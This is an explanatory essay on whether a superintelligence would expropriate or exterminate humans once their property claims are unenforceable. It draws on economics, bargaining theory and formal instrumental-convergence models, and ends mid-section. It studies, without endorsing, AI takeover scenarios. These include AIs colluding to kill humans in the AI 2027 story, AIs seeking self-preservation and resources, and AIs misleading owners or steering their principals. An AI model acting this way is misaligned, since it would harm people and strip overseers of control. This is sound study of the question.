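# Would a superintelligence exterminate humans and take their resources once human claims can no longer be enforced?

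## What is the scenario, and what does it assume?

A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking and planning. None exists yet, though several companies are trying to build one. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued for years about what would happen to people if one existed, including what would happen to their property. Suppose machines do all the useful work and also control the police, the courts and the armies. Humans would still need food, shelter and energy, and they would still hold title to land, shares and savings, but they could no longer enforce their ownership. The question is whether the machines would then take what humans own, and whether humans would die as a result.

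An enforceable claim is a right to something that its holder, or someone acting for the holder, can make others respect. In ordinary life, people usually rely on others to enforce their claims. Few homeowners could hold their house against a determined gang, but courts and police act for them. Expropriation means taking what someone owns without consent or fair payment, by force or by changing the law. Extermination means the death of all or nearly all biological humans, whether or not anyone intended it.

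### The steps

The scenario runs as follows.

1. Machines replace human labour. They become both cheaper and more capable than people in virtually every job.
2. Humans live as rentiers. A rentier is someone who lives on income from property and not from work. Here that means dividends, rents and pensions, with state benefits for people who own nothing.
3. Enforcement passes to machines. AIs come to run the police, the courts and the armies along with everything else.
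4. Human claims lapse. The deeds and share registers may survive, but nobody with the strength to uphold them acts for the humans whose names they carry.
5. AIs take the land, the energy and the materials.
6. People die, either because they cannot live without what they have lost or because the AIs kill them to get it.

Whether AI replaces human labour and leaves people living on capital income is a question of economics. Whether AIs take over the enforcement of human claims depends on what people choose to delegate or fail to keep under their own control. Everything after that depends on what the AIs want, which is the subject of most of the disagreement. Someone can accept that humans will end up powerless and living on capital income, yet still deny that AIs will take their property.

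### Rich rentiers under a strong law

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early, hopeful version of the rentier's position in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compared life among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and cares mainly about prices, company and safety from theft. The robots' values would matter little to a human in that position as long as the robots respected property. Hanson thought humans could prosper for a long time if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves.

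The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) works out the economics of this scenario in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, assuming little regulation, strong protection of property rights, and a moderately rapid arrival of cheap digital minds. Once a machine can fully substitute for a worker, the wage for that work falls to the cost of running the machine, which may be far less than a human needs to stay alive. Capital has long earned roughly 30% of world income and labour the other 70%. If AI counts as capital, capital's share rises to nearly 100%, while world output grows enormously. Humans who still owned the capital would earn no wages but be extremely rich.

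Not everyone has wealth, and Bostrom notes that 30% of the population in Denmark and Sweden report negative wealth. People without it would need a funded pension, charity or a government that taxes those who do have it. He thinks the money would be easy to find, since a single country could pay every human a generous living wage with a share of its income no larger than many countries now spend on foreign aid.

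Some economists doubt that wages would collapse. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, reports Tyler Cowen's view that smart machines will always complement people, because wealthy patients will keep paying for a human doctor who persuades, coaches and consoles them. The guide answers that if a machine could do everything a human does, the human could earn no more than the machine costs to run. Even if Cowen is right, these workers would depend on the spending of rich humans, and would lose their jobs if their employers lost their capital.

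Bostrom compares humans with horses, whose population in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Once tractors and cars had taken over their work, horses were no longer worth the expense of keeping, and owners sold many of them to meatpackers. Humans differ, in Bostrom's view, because they own capital and can organise politically to use the state's power to tax. Both advantages depend on enforcement, so humans would lose them if they could enforce neither their property rights nor their votes.

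He acknowledges that where protection of property is less than perfect, the more efficient machines may move wealth from humans to themselves "by hook or by crook", and that guarding the wealth would also cost money. At digital speeds, humans could lose everything before they had time to react. He gives this possibility two sentences. *Superintelligence 18*, the guide to the next part of the chapter, says that humans would do quite well if they had some capital, kept most of it from thieves and tricksters, and did not multiply too fast. It does not treat these risks as very large. That seems fair for a world with working courts, but this scenario assumes that the courts no longer work for humans.

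Humans can also lose ground while everyone obeys the law. Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that human owners would have to capture all new wealth to keep their share of a growing economy. If 1% leaks to AIs in each round of investment, the human share after *n* rounds is 0.99 to the power *n*. People need not become poorer as this share falls. If the economy grows 5% a round, then after 100 rounds humans hold about 37% of an economy some 130 times larger, so their wealth has grown about 48-fold. Millidge therefore expects people to live better for a long while as they lose power.

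The catch is that some things, such as land, are in fixed supply. The amount of land does not grow with the economy, so how much of it a buyer can afford depends on his share of total spending. Millidge mentions pricing humans out of energy as one course the AIs could take. A tenant has to buy food whatever it costs, while a farmer who owns his fields outright can refuse to sell them, but only as long as somebody enforces his ownership.

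### Why humans would look wasteful

An AI is goal-directed if it chooses actions by how well their expected results serve some aim. Such an AI compares each use of a resource with what else the resource could do for that aim.

A person eating 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on roughly 100 watts, and farming, housing and heating add a good deal to that. The same energy could run processors, and the field that grows the food could hold solar panels or a factory. Bostrom expects hardware designed by a superintelligence to compute more efficiently than a biological brain. If the AI values something it can produce more of with more energy and matter, such as computation, copies of itself or research results, then each living human slightly reduces how much it can produce. Humans would look wasteful only in this sense, which requires no hatred or contempt and applies equally to a forest or a coral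 reef.

Indifference and slight preference need separate names because different arguments apply to them. Indifference means giving human survival no weight at all. An indifferent AI compares the resources a person uses with what the person contributes, which is close to nothing once machines do all the useful work. A slight preference means giving human survival a very small weight, such as a billionth of one's resources. Horses show how a preference can matter. Their number in the United States recovered to just under 10 million, by Bostrom's figures, mostly because Americans had grown rich enough to ride for pleasure, not because horses were useful.

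The comparison also assumes that the superintelligence has an aim that more resources would always help it achieve. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, contrasts two trading systems. One aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The other aims only to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, so it would have no use for a continent's resources. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AIs will develop unlimited aims like the first system's, but he guesses that they will not seek power insatiably. If he is right, a superintelligence would lack the motive that the scenario assumes, even if human claims could no longer be enforced.

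The scenario also assumes that no AI strong enough to enforce human claims is loyal to humans. Bostrom observes that if engineers had completely solved the problem of controlling AIs, a human could have an AI manage her savings at no cost and with no conflict of interest. The AI would act for her, so her claims would remain enforceable even though she could not enforce them herself.

### Property, death and restraint

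People discussing the scenario often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether AIs would take human property, whether taking it would kill people, and whether anything would make the AIs hold back.

AIs might want resources without wanting anyone's in particular. Bales distinguishes gaining a resource at no one's expense, as when a new mining technique makes more of it available, from stealing it or using up a limited supply. An AI that mined the asteroids, for example, would not be taking anyone's property. According to Millidge, whether humans survive in the long run depends partly on how far humans and AIs want the same resources, and on whether AIs find it easier to keep expanding elsewhere than to fight humans for what is here.

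AIs could take human property without killing anyone. If they seized every share, factory and satellite but left farms and houses alone, the former owners would be poor but alive. Industrial expansion, the rapid growth of machine industry after a takeover, could kill people who still legally owned all their property, by making the Earth uninhabitable through heat or pollution. AIs might also kill for safety, since humans left alone could try to shut an AI down or build a rival to it. AIs would have that motive even if humans owned nothing worth taking.

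Even if AIs would gain something by taking everything, and people could not survive that, an AI might still leave people enough to live on. It might slightly prefer to do so, expect to lose too much in a fight, want to keep a bargain it has made, or fear how a third party would respond. These reasons are very different, so an argument against one often doesn't address the others.

The words for losing power are confused in the same way. Takeover means AIs gaining effectively all power against the wishes of humans. Disempowerment means humans losing control over what happens, and people may survive it. Bales divides disempowerment into three kinds. Under domination, AIs hold illegitimate power over what people do. Under incapacitation, people lose the capacity to obtain food and shelter and to build decent lives. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation.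 Of the three, incapacitation is the one that can be fatal. A disenfranchised humanity could be healthy, rich and entertained, though Bales adds that it would have lost a safeguard, since many decisions today are made by people who care whether humanity continues. The probability of takeover is therefore not the probability of extermination, and most of the dispute is about the gap between them.

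### One dominant AI, or many

A single dominant AI is one AI, or one unified group of copies, that is stronger than everyone else combined. A society of AIs contains many AIs with different aims, none of them stronger than the rest combined. Hanson's retirees and Bostrom's rentiers both live in a society of AIs, and several of the reasons for hope apply only in such a society. A single dominant AI has no neighbours it must share a common law with, and humans have no second power to turn to for help. Only its own aims, or something outside its reach, can restrain it. In a society of AIs, as Bales notes, humans might ally with some AIs against others, and an AI that resorted to force would take a real risk.

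A society of AIs is not necessarily safer for humans than a single dominant AI. An AI that sets aside land for humans has less to invest than a competitor that doesn't, and it may fall behind over time. In Millidge's account, long-run human survival depends partly on how intense this competition is. A single dominant AI with a slight preference for human survival could act on it forever, because it would have no competitors to fall behind. The AIs in a society might also find that they give up the least by making deals with each other at humans' expense.

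A society of many AIs also may not last, so protections that depend on it may be temporary. Bostrom describes two AI projects that become superintelligent a few days apart, too close together for either to dominate. If research at machine speed then completes a second breakthrough within hours, the lead of a few days becomes decisive, though rapid spying or copying could cancel it.

The "race" ending of AI 2027, a forecast in story form published in April 2025, combines most of these elements. American and Chinese leaders, each afraid of falling behind, place AIs throughout their governments and armed forces, and a robot economy grows up around the AIs. The American and Chinese AIs, neither of which cares about people, strike a deal and design a successor that replaces them both and has no rival. By then most humans live on a luxurious basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs.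 The successor gets official permission to expand into areas where humans live, finds the remaining humans an obstacle, and kills them all in mid-2030, keeping scans of their brains for study or possible revival. The property laws are never repealed, but the government that might have enforced them has long been taking the AI's advice. In the alternative ending, a committee of officials and company leaders keeps a superintelligence loyal to itself, and humanity survives at the committee's discretion.

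## How could human claims stop being enforceable?

### What stands behind a deed

Judges, bailiffs, police and soldiers can enforce a homeowner's deed without caring about the owner. They do it because they are paid, because they would get into trouble if they refused, and because they own things themselves and want the same protection.

Governments also have practical reasons to protect people who are neither rich nor powerful. They tax workers' earnings, recruit soldiers from the population, and know that angry people can strike or revolt. Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) describes a common explanation of democracy, in which industrialisation gave economic power to a mass of workers who could easily organise, and political power followed. If that is right, people who lose their economic power to machines should expect to lose their political power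 too.

Automation weakens each of these supports. Once AIs judge cases and keep the land register, no human judge or clerk can refuse an order or warn the public about it. An obedient robot army would fire on a crowd if ordered to, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do. A strike puts no pressure on anyone if nobody needs the strikers' work. Revolt becomes harder too, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a ruling elite with a robotic military would not need popular support to put one down. Elections might continue, but they decide who governs only if whoever commands the armed forces accepts the result.

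*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states through many small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. A co-author, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, lists non-economic reasons why states stay under human control: humans do the thinking needed to run them, humans staff their security forces, humans can revolt, and formal mechanisms such as elections give humans a say. The co-author expects states to depend less on humans in all these ways at roughly the same time as labour's share of income falls.

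A government that no longer needs taxpayers may still need soldiers, and soldiers can protect their families' pensions. If it stops needing both within a few years, people have no leverage left. But governments might not stop needing people all at once. A country could require officers and judges to be human long after its private firms had stopped hiring people. The main pressure against such a rule would come from abroad, since an army that waits for human decisions might lose to one that doesn't.

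### Why a promise to share later is worth so little

Humans who saw this coming might try to make a deal while they were still strong. They would let the AIs grow, and in return the AIs would leave them a generous share of the world's resources. Political scientists who study war have examined the difficulty with such deals.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight. War is destructive, so some division of what is in dispute would leave both sides better off than fighting. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will be free to break it later and cannot bind itself now. States have no higher court to hold them to an agreement. A rising state may sincerely promise moderation, but both sides know it will have good reason to demand more once it is strong. Bargaining can fail this way even if neither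 side is especially greedy or mistaken about the other's intentions. Fearon argues that the declining state may attack even if it expects no attack, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

Fearon gives the Winter War of 1939 as a possible example. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more.

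A two-period example shows how bad the problem could be between humans and AIs. The second period is far longer than the first, so it contains nearly all the value. Humans would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period and 0.01 in the second. A war in either period destroys 10% of everything, and the winner takes what is left. Each side wants as much as it can get. The table gives each side's expected share of the total.

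| Outcome | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 72% | 18% |
| A lasting deal that both prefer to war now | 77% | 23% |
| War later | 0.9% | 89.1% |
| Peace later, if humans bargain as well as possible | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| Peace later, if the AIs dictate terms | 0.9% | 99.1% |

If humans fight now, they have an 80% chance of getting the 90% that survives the war, so they can expect 72%. The 77:23 deal is better than war for both sides because it saves the 10% that war would destroy. But in the second period the AIs could expect 89.1% from fighting, so they would have no reason to settle for 23%. Humans could then keep at most 10.9%, and only if they captured the whole benefit of avoiding a war. If the AIs dictated terms, humans would get only the 0.9% they could expect from fighting. Humans who think ahead would therefore expect a promise of 77% to yield between 0.9% and 10.9%. The AIs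 could hand over everything they had in the first period as compensation, but that period is too short for this to help much.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition. Let Δ be the increase in the rising side's probability of winning, and *d* the fraction of everything that a war destroys. If the parties are patient enough, the declining side prefers to fight at once whenever

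Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

In the example Δ is 0.79, so humans would do better to fight now unless war destroyed more than about 44% of everything. This holds even if they would get the best possible bargain later. A related danger is that each side attacks because attacking is its best strategy whatever the other does. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* models relations between humans and AIs under present law this way.

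Humans might still let the moment pass because they are neither united nor well informed about how strong AIs will become, whereas Fearon and Powell treat each side as a single actor that knows the odds. A government that delegates its defence to AIs may gain power relative to its neighbours even as humans in general lose power. Humans might also use what strength they have against each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, and warns of a significant risk of war before any of them succeeds.

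Power might also shift so slowly that no single step is worth a war. With *d* at 10%, Powell's condition holds only if the AIs' chance of winning rises by more than about 11 percentage points at once. If it climbs from 20% to 99% in eight equal steps, each step is just under 10 points, so the condition never holds. Powell also discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that confers military strength. The states never fight as long as small concessions change the odds only slightly. Instead, one state makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other indifferent between fighting and giving way. Humans who handed over their institutions in this way would avoid a war, but they would end up with a 1% chance of winning one and whatever the AIs then chose to concede.

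Fearon does mention a remedy, which is for a rising state to give away or limit some sources of its new strength so that its rival has less reason to attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this reason. AIs could do something similar by leaving humans in control of power stations or chip factories. But their greatest advantage would be their intelligence, which they could not hand over the way a state hands over territory.

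The example suggests another remedy: making war more destructive. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) imagine giving each citizen some valuable equipment fitted with a "kill switch" that lets the owner shut it down or destroy it. They offer this as an extreme case to illustrate what tangible control over capital would mean, and they acknowledge the immense risks of building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure. If the switches guaranteed that any war would destroy half of everything, the AIs could expect only 49.5% of the original total from a war they were 99% sure to win, so humans could hold out for as much as 50.5%. Humans would also have no reason to attack early, since the loss would exceed the 44% threshold. These results depend on the switches still working after a superintelligence has had time to study them.

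Trammell and Patel make the same point more generally. People can have power because production needs them or because they can destroy things, and the ability to destroy may remain widespread after human labour has lost its value. They give engineered viruses as a worrying example, and hope for a milder form of leverage that would still let people demand a say in how laws are written. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replies that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, so a state that runs on machines has little to fear from them. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to shrink or confine its human population. The reply is persuasive about viruses but weaker about kill switches, which threaten the machines themselves. However, the AIs would have just as strong a reason to get rid of those.

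### Losing property within the law

AIs could acquire what humans own without breaking a promise or a law. Legislatures often change property law, and owners sell or give away property. Even honest courts would protect humans only as far as the law at the time did.

A land tax is probably the simplest way humans could lose their claims. Economists often favour taxing land because a tax does not reduce the amount of it, and Trammell and Patel note that owners cannot move it abroad. They add that nobody will want to own an acre if the yearly tax exceeds what the acre can earn. If an electorate consisting mostly of AIs taxed each plot at what it would earn in its most profitable use, a family whose flat could house a small data centre would owe a data centre's rent. An AI company next door would pay the same rate, so the law would not single out humans, but the family would have to find the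 money elsewhere or leave. A tax on matter would go further, because people would owe it on the carbon and phosphorus in their own bodies.

To pass a confiscatory tax, AIs would need votes or control over the officials who write tax law. If every running copy of an AI had a vote, AIs could outnumber humans as soon as they had enough computers. Humans could deny AIs the vote or add a constitutional ban on taxing a person's home or body. The ban would last as long as courts applied it and nobody amended the constitution to remove it. AIs might also hesitate to pass such a tax for fear that other AIs would one day use the precedent against them.

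Even without a tax, rents could rise beyond what humans can afford. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to the owners of natural resources at about 5%. They think it may stay low for a long time, but expect it to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. By then the cost of nearly everything would be the cost of land, energy and raw materials. In Millidge's arithmetic, 1% of the economy passes to AIs in each round of investment. If the economy grows 5% a round, then after 500 rounds humans are about 260 million times richer than at the start but hold only about 0.7% of the economy. If land prices have kept pace with the economy, human wealth then buys less than a hundredth of the land it could buy at the start.

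People who already owned enough land to live on would be protected from rising rents, but not from a rising land tax. Pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre, so the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres. Trammell and Ho mention that people might use a basic income to buy family farms if they wanted more tangible control over what supports them.

People with no capital depend on claims against the state, such as pensions and benefits, and these could fail while property rights are still enforced. Governments would have to fund them by taxing capital, and capital can move abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries. When one country raises its taxes, the investor puts all new money in the other. The low-tax country ends up with twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if returns are 5% a year, and within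 a year if they are 100%. The country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and be able to threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it. Pensioners in other countries could then lose their income.

Owners might also sign their property away. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post about the idea that today's shareholders will one day own other worlds, argues that an advanced AI could surely find some legally binding way to get people to do this. Courts today can set aside contracts obtained by fraud or undue influence, but an owner might never realise that an AI had misled him. Preventing people from selling at all is a more reliable protection. Trammell and Patel expect greater use of family trusts that pay heirs an income without letting them spend the capital quickly, and some proposals for giving every citizen shares would restrict the sale of those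 shares. A person cannot be talked out of property that she has no power to sell, but a trustee can still mismanage it, and if the trustee is an AI, she again depends on its loyalty.

### Human owners who grow ever richer

Trammell and Patel describe a future in which humans keep their property and some become unimaginably rich. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because capital needed workers to use it. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful to him than the first two. As capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Once robots can use the hammers, additional capital stays useful however much of it there is, and this limit on inequality disappears.

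Wealth is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. They give a figure of 0.75 for wealth in the United States. The coefficient for ownership of public company shares is well over 0.9, since the richest 1% of households hold 54% of the shares and the poorer half hold 1%. Once all income comes from capital, the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich keep saving at higher rates and earning higher returns, inequality will keep growing. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or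 to their heirs.

A result about investment narrows the group of winners further. The Kelly rule tells an investor how much to stake on each opportunity to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose everyone saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, and at least some people roughly follow the rule. Setting technicalities aside, the probability that those people own at least 99% of the world, or any other fraction short of all of it, approaches 1 over time. In the long run, the people who own nearly everything are those who start rich, save patiently, follow the Kelly rule and can commit to continuing.

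That description fits an AI better than any human. An AI doesn't retire or support children, and Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to get AIs to commit to a policy. If AIs are allowed to own property, the argument that wealth would concentrate in a few human dynasties becomes an argument that it would concentrate in AIs. A human who spends 1% of her wealth each year falls behind an AI that spends nothing by the same factor as in Millidge's example, even if both earn the same returns and neither cheats the other.

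Investors would probably not all earn the same returns. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, and ordinary savers cannot buy into most of them. Trammell and Patel see this as a reason to expect large investors to outpace small ones. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, citing Millidge, concludes instead that the human share of capital would fall towards zero, because new technology creates new forms of capital, investors cannot buy a share of everything when they lack information about it, and AIs will be the ones with the information. A ban on AI ownership would slow this down, but AIs that managed human-owned companies would still decide in practice what those companies did.

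Other critics doubt that property law would survive long enough for any of this to matter. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd to assume that such capable AI would remain subject to human control and the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control of it. He also expects people's understanding of property to change considerably if abundance arrives. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are entries in government databases that hold only because some owner, state or other organisation has the power to back them. A chief executive with a superintelligence loyal to him would have little reason to step down just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him, and a superintelligence loyal to nobody would have even less reason to obey the board.

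In a comment under the post, someone who is evidently the blogger Scott Alexander argues that wealth could survive. Companies already train their AIs to follow written specifications that tell them to serve users, obey national law and defer to the company. If that method improved enough to work on a superintelligence, the new order could develop out of the existing one. The people in charge would be rich and attached to the present system, and nobody would have time to organise a revolution. This is a reasonable account of how property could last, but it assumes that the AIs remain obedient and keep enforcing human claims.

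Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows from a particular model of inequality, and they limit their case for redistribution to the time that democracy lasts. Their economics could be entirely correct and humans could still lose everything. Their remedy, a steep tax on large holdings of capital, is also in some tension with their forecast. A state strong enough to take a quadrillionaire's factories for the benefit of other humans could also take them for the benefit of AIs, depending on who controls the state.

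### A city that mice own

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the critics' case with a thought experiment that uses no economics. It describes a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it, and the law requires the human residents to obey and to use the property for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power, because an arrangement so far from the real balance of power is unlikely to last. They do not claim to know when the revolution would come or what government would follow it.

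The humans in this city might not need a revolution. Somebody has to write the options on the board, decide which square a mouse has stepped on, and work out what would benefit the mice. A resident who did these jobs could run the city for his own benefit while obeying every vote. Rich humans with AI advisers might be in a similar position to the mice, since they would choose among options the advisers drafted and learn the results from the advisers' reports.

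An important weakness of the analogy is that mice did not make humans. If mice had bred the residents over many generations to want what is good for mice, the prediction would be much less obvious. AI companies are trying to do something like this, and people dispute whether they can succeed with a superintelligence. Some people today also own property that they cannot defend or even understand, such as infants who inherit money and adults with severe dementia. Guardians and courts usually look after it for them, because other people care about the owners and because everyone has been a child and may become infirm. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their prediction is not certain. The city of mice shows that legal title alone gives its holders very little, but it does not show what the residents want.

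### Must human claims lapse?

None of these arguments shows that human claims must lapse. As human labour and human soldiers lose value, people lose the ability to compel respect for their claims, but others may respect them anyway. Trammell and Ho call it perhaps too fatalistic to assume that support would end. Almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour it does not value highly, including the disabled and the elderly, and no law of nature prevents this from continuing. They compare such support to the way taxpayers sustain a legal system that punishes anyone who stops paying. The comparison with pensioners is only partly reassuring, because pensioners vote, younger voters have parents, and most workers expect to grow old, while an AI does not expect to become human.

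Trammell and Ho also consider an arrangement without any government, in which the owners of robots cooperate with one another on the condition that each gives something to everyone else every year. This could last indefinitely, but a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end it, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Human property would face the same risk if AIs upheld it only because each expected the others to do so.

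The commitment problem in Fearon's and Powell's models assumes that each side wants more of whatever they are dividing. If an AI wants humans to keep their share, its rising chance of winning a war is no threat to them, just as a parent's strength is usually no threat to a child. Humans could largely rely on a promise from such an AI, but they would need some way to tell it apart from an AI that merely said the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs may be able to check one another's trustworthiness by inspecting each other's minds, but they doubt that humans could do the same. Humans might therefore have to decide whether to trust an AI before knowing which kind it was.

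The case for pessimism is stronger over longer periods. Suppose human claims face a 1% chance of lapsing each year and, once lost, never return. Their chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and their chance of surviving a thousand years is roughly one in 23,000. But the annual risk need not stay constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance that the claims survive forever is about 82%. Trammell and Patel allow that people might use AI to lock in a more stable world, which could make the risk fall in this way. But if AIs that did not care about human property were in control when that stability began, it could make the loss of human claims permanent.

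## Why would an indifferent superintelligence take what humans need to live?

People who can no longer enforce their claims keep their property until someone else wants it. The main argument that an indifferent superintelligence would want it is that land, energy and materials would help with almost any aim the AI might have. Space holds far more matter and energy than Earth does, which might seem a reason for the AI to go elsewhere and leave farms and power stations alone, but using the resources of space would not stop it from using Earth's as well.

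### Why most aims go better with more resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. One of its examples, which *AI prediction case study 5* discusses, is a superintelligent chess computer programmed only to play well. It would still protect itself, because it couldn't win games if it were switched off. It would also try to get more hardware, because that would help it find better moves.

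Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 article and called it instrumental convergence. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. He argues that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Standard examples are surviving and acquiring resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build computers that search for a proof.

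The instrumental convergence thesis usually comes with the orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal. If both are true, someone could predict that a superintelligence would want resources without knowing its final goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare this to a weak player predicting that a very strong chess program will win without being able to predict its next move.

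### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to express this reasoning mathematically. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent places a value on the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

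In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of bits, set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose humans live in a region of four bits that the agent does not care about, and the only region it does care about contains four 0s. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to flip the other two, and it ends up with two 1s. If it burns the human region, it has enough energy to flip all four of its own 0s.

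Now suppose there are a million 0s outside the human region. The agent can make 500,000 1s without touching the humans' four bits, or 500,002 if it burns them. Burning them adds only four parts in a million to the agent's total, but the agent still does it because its score includes no penalty for doing so.

The general results concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan within one region that gives back all the resources it uses and also produces new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the human region offers a cheap lunch that needs nothing the agent's plan for the other regions is using, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal plan for an indifferent agent takes resources from the human region. The same holds for an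 agent that cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than Δ*u*, the most that the region's condition could change the agent's score. In the example with a million 0s, an agent that valued an untouched human region at more than two 1s would leave it alone.

An agent can care about a region and still harm the people in it. An agent that wants 1s in the human region will turn the 0s there into 1s or burn them for energy, even if the inhabitants preferred the original pattern. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect most such agents to satisfy human preferences poorly, because those preferences are complicated and the agents push the world towards an extreme.

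The theorems prove only that an indifferent agent would take something from the human region, and a single solar panel in the Sahara would be enough. In the toy world, the agent strips the region completely because every bit is equally easy to burn and every unit of energy has a use. On the real Earth, some resources would take more effort to extract than they were worth, though farmland and fresh water are unlikely to be among them. The model also scores only the final state of the universe, so it can't be used to predict whether the agent would reach the human region in the first week or after ten thousand years.

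Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other simplifications. Their agent can always find the best plan, which no real machine can do, and it stands outside the world it acts on. The model can include other powerful agents only if the first agent can predict how they will respond. The regions affect each other only through the agent's shared pool of resources. This assumption probably makes the model too optimistic for humans, since real factories in one region can poison or overheat the next.

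### Does Earth repay the cost of taking it?

In a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares, a co-author of the model, argues in ordinary language that an AI would have reason to harvest the biosphere if it contains more energy than it takes to collect, even if better sources exist elsewhere. He is mainly answering the objection that Earth has so little energy compared with the rest of the universe that an AI would mine asteroids instead. He replies that the AI could do both.

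An AI deciding whether to collect a resource has to consider what else its machines could be doing. Early on, a robot felling trees could be building solar panels instead, which might be more useful. The formal model allows for this by counting only resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle. An indifferent AI might ignore the forests for a while and turn to them once it had machines to spare. Soares thinks it would also be in a hurry. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that launched its probes slightly sooner could reach more of them.

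Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he has not done the calculation for years. The figure appears to be about right. His paper with Benson-Tilsen, citing a 2000 work by Robert Freitas, gives about 10 million joules per square metre from a day's sunlight and a further 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. Because Soares co-wrote it, the paper is not an independent check, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Land plants contain some 450 billion tonnes of carbon, which corresponds to about a trillion tonnes of dry matter. At 18 million joules per kilogram, spread over 149 million square kilometres of land, that is about 120 million joules per square metre.

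Burning everything alive on land would release about as much energy as sunlight brings to that land in ten days, and an AI could do it only once. The sun gives off that much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Human bodies hold less than a thousandth of the energy in life on land, so Yudkowsky's much-quoted remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else describes a very small gain. Farmland would be worth far more to the AI than the people or their crops, because it could hold solar panels and factories for as long as the sun shines.

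An AI could also kill everyone without taking anything on Earth. Soares imagines it surrounding the sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. Earth would then freeze, even if the AI had no use for the planet.

Heat could kill people much sooner. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment under the post, considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation both more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. People now use about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. That is about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with around 240 watts of absorbed sunlight. If a machine economy running on nuclear fusion started at today's level and doubled its energy use every year, it would release about 40 watts per square metre after ten years. That would warm the planet by roughly 10°C, before counting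 any further warming from melting ice or extra water vapour. Three years later the warming would be about 60°C. Machines running on ground-based solar panels would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but the panels would take up land that people need.

The AI might notice all this and still not change its plans. It would avoid overheating the Earth if heat damaged its own machines, but machines could tolerate temperatures at which crops fail. An indifferent AI would have no reason to keep the Earth cool enough for humans to grow food.

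### Humans who might build another one

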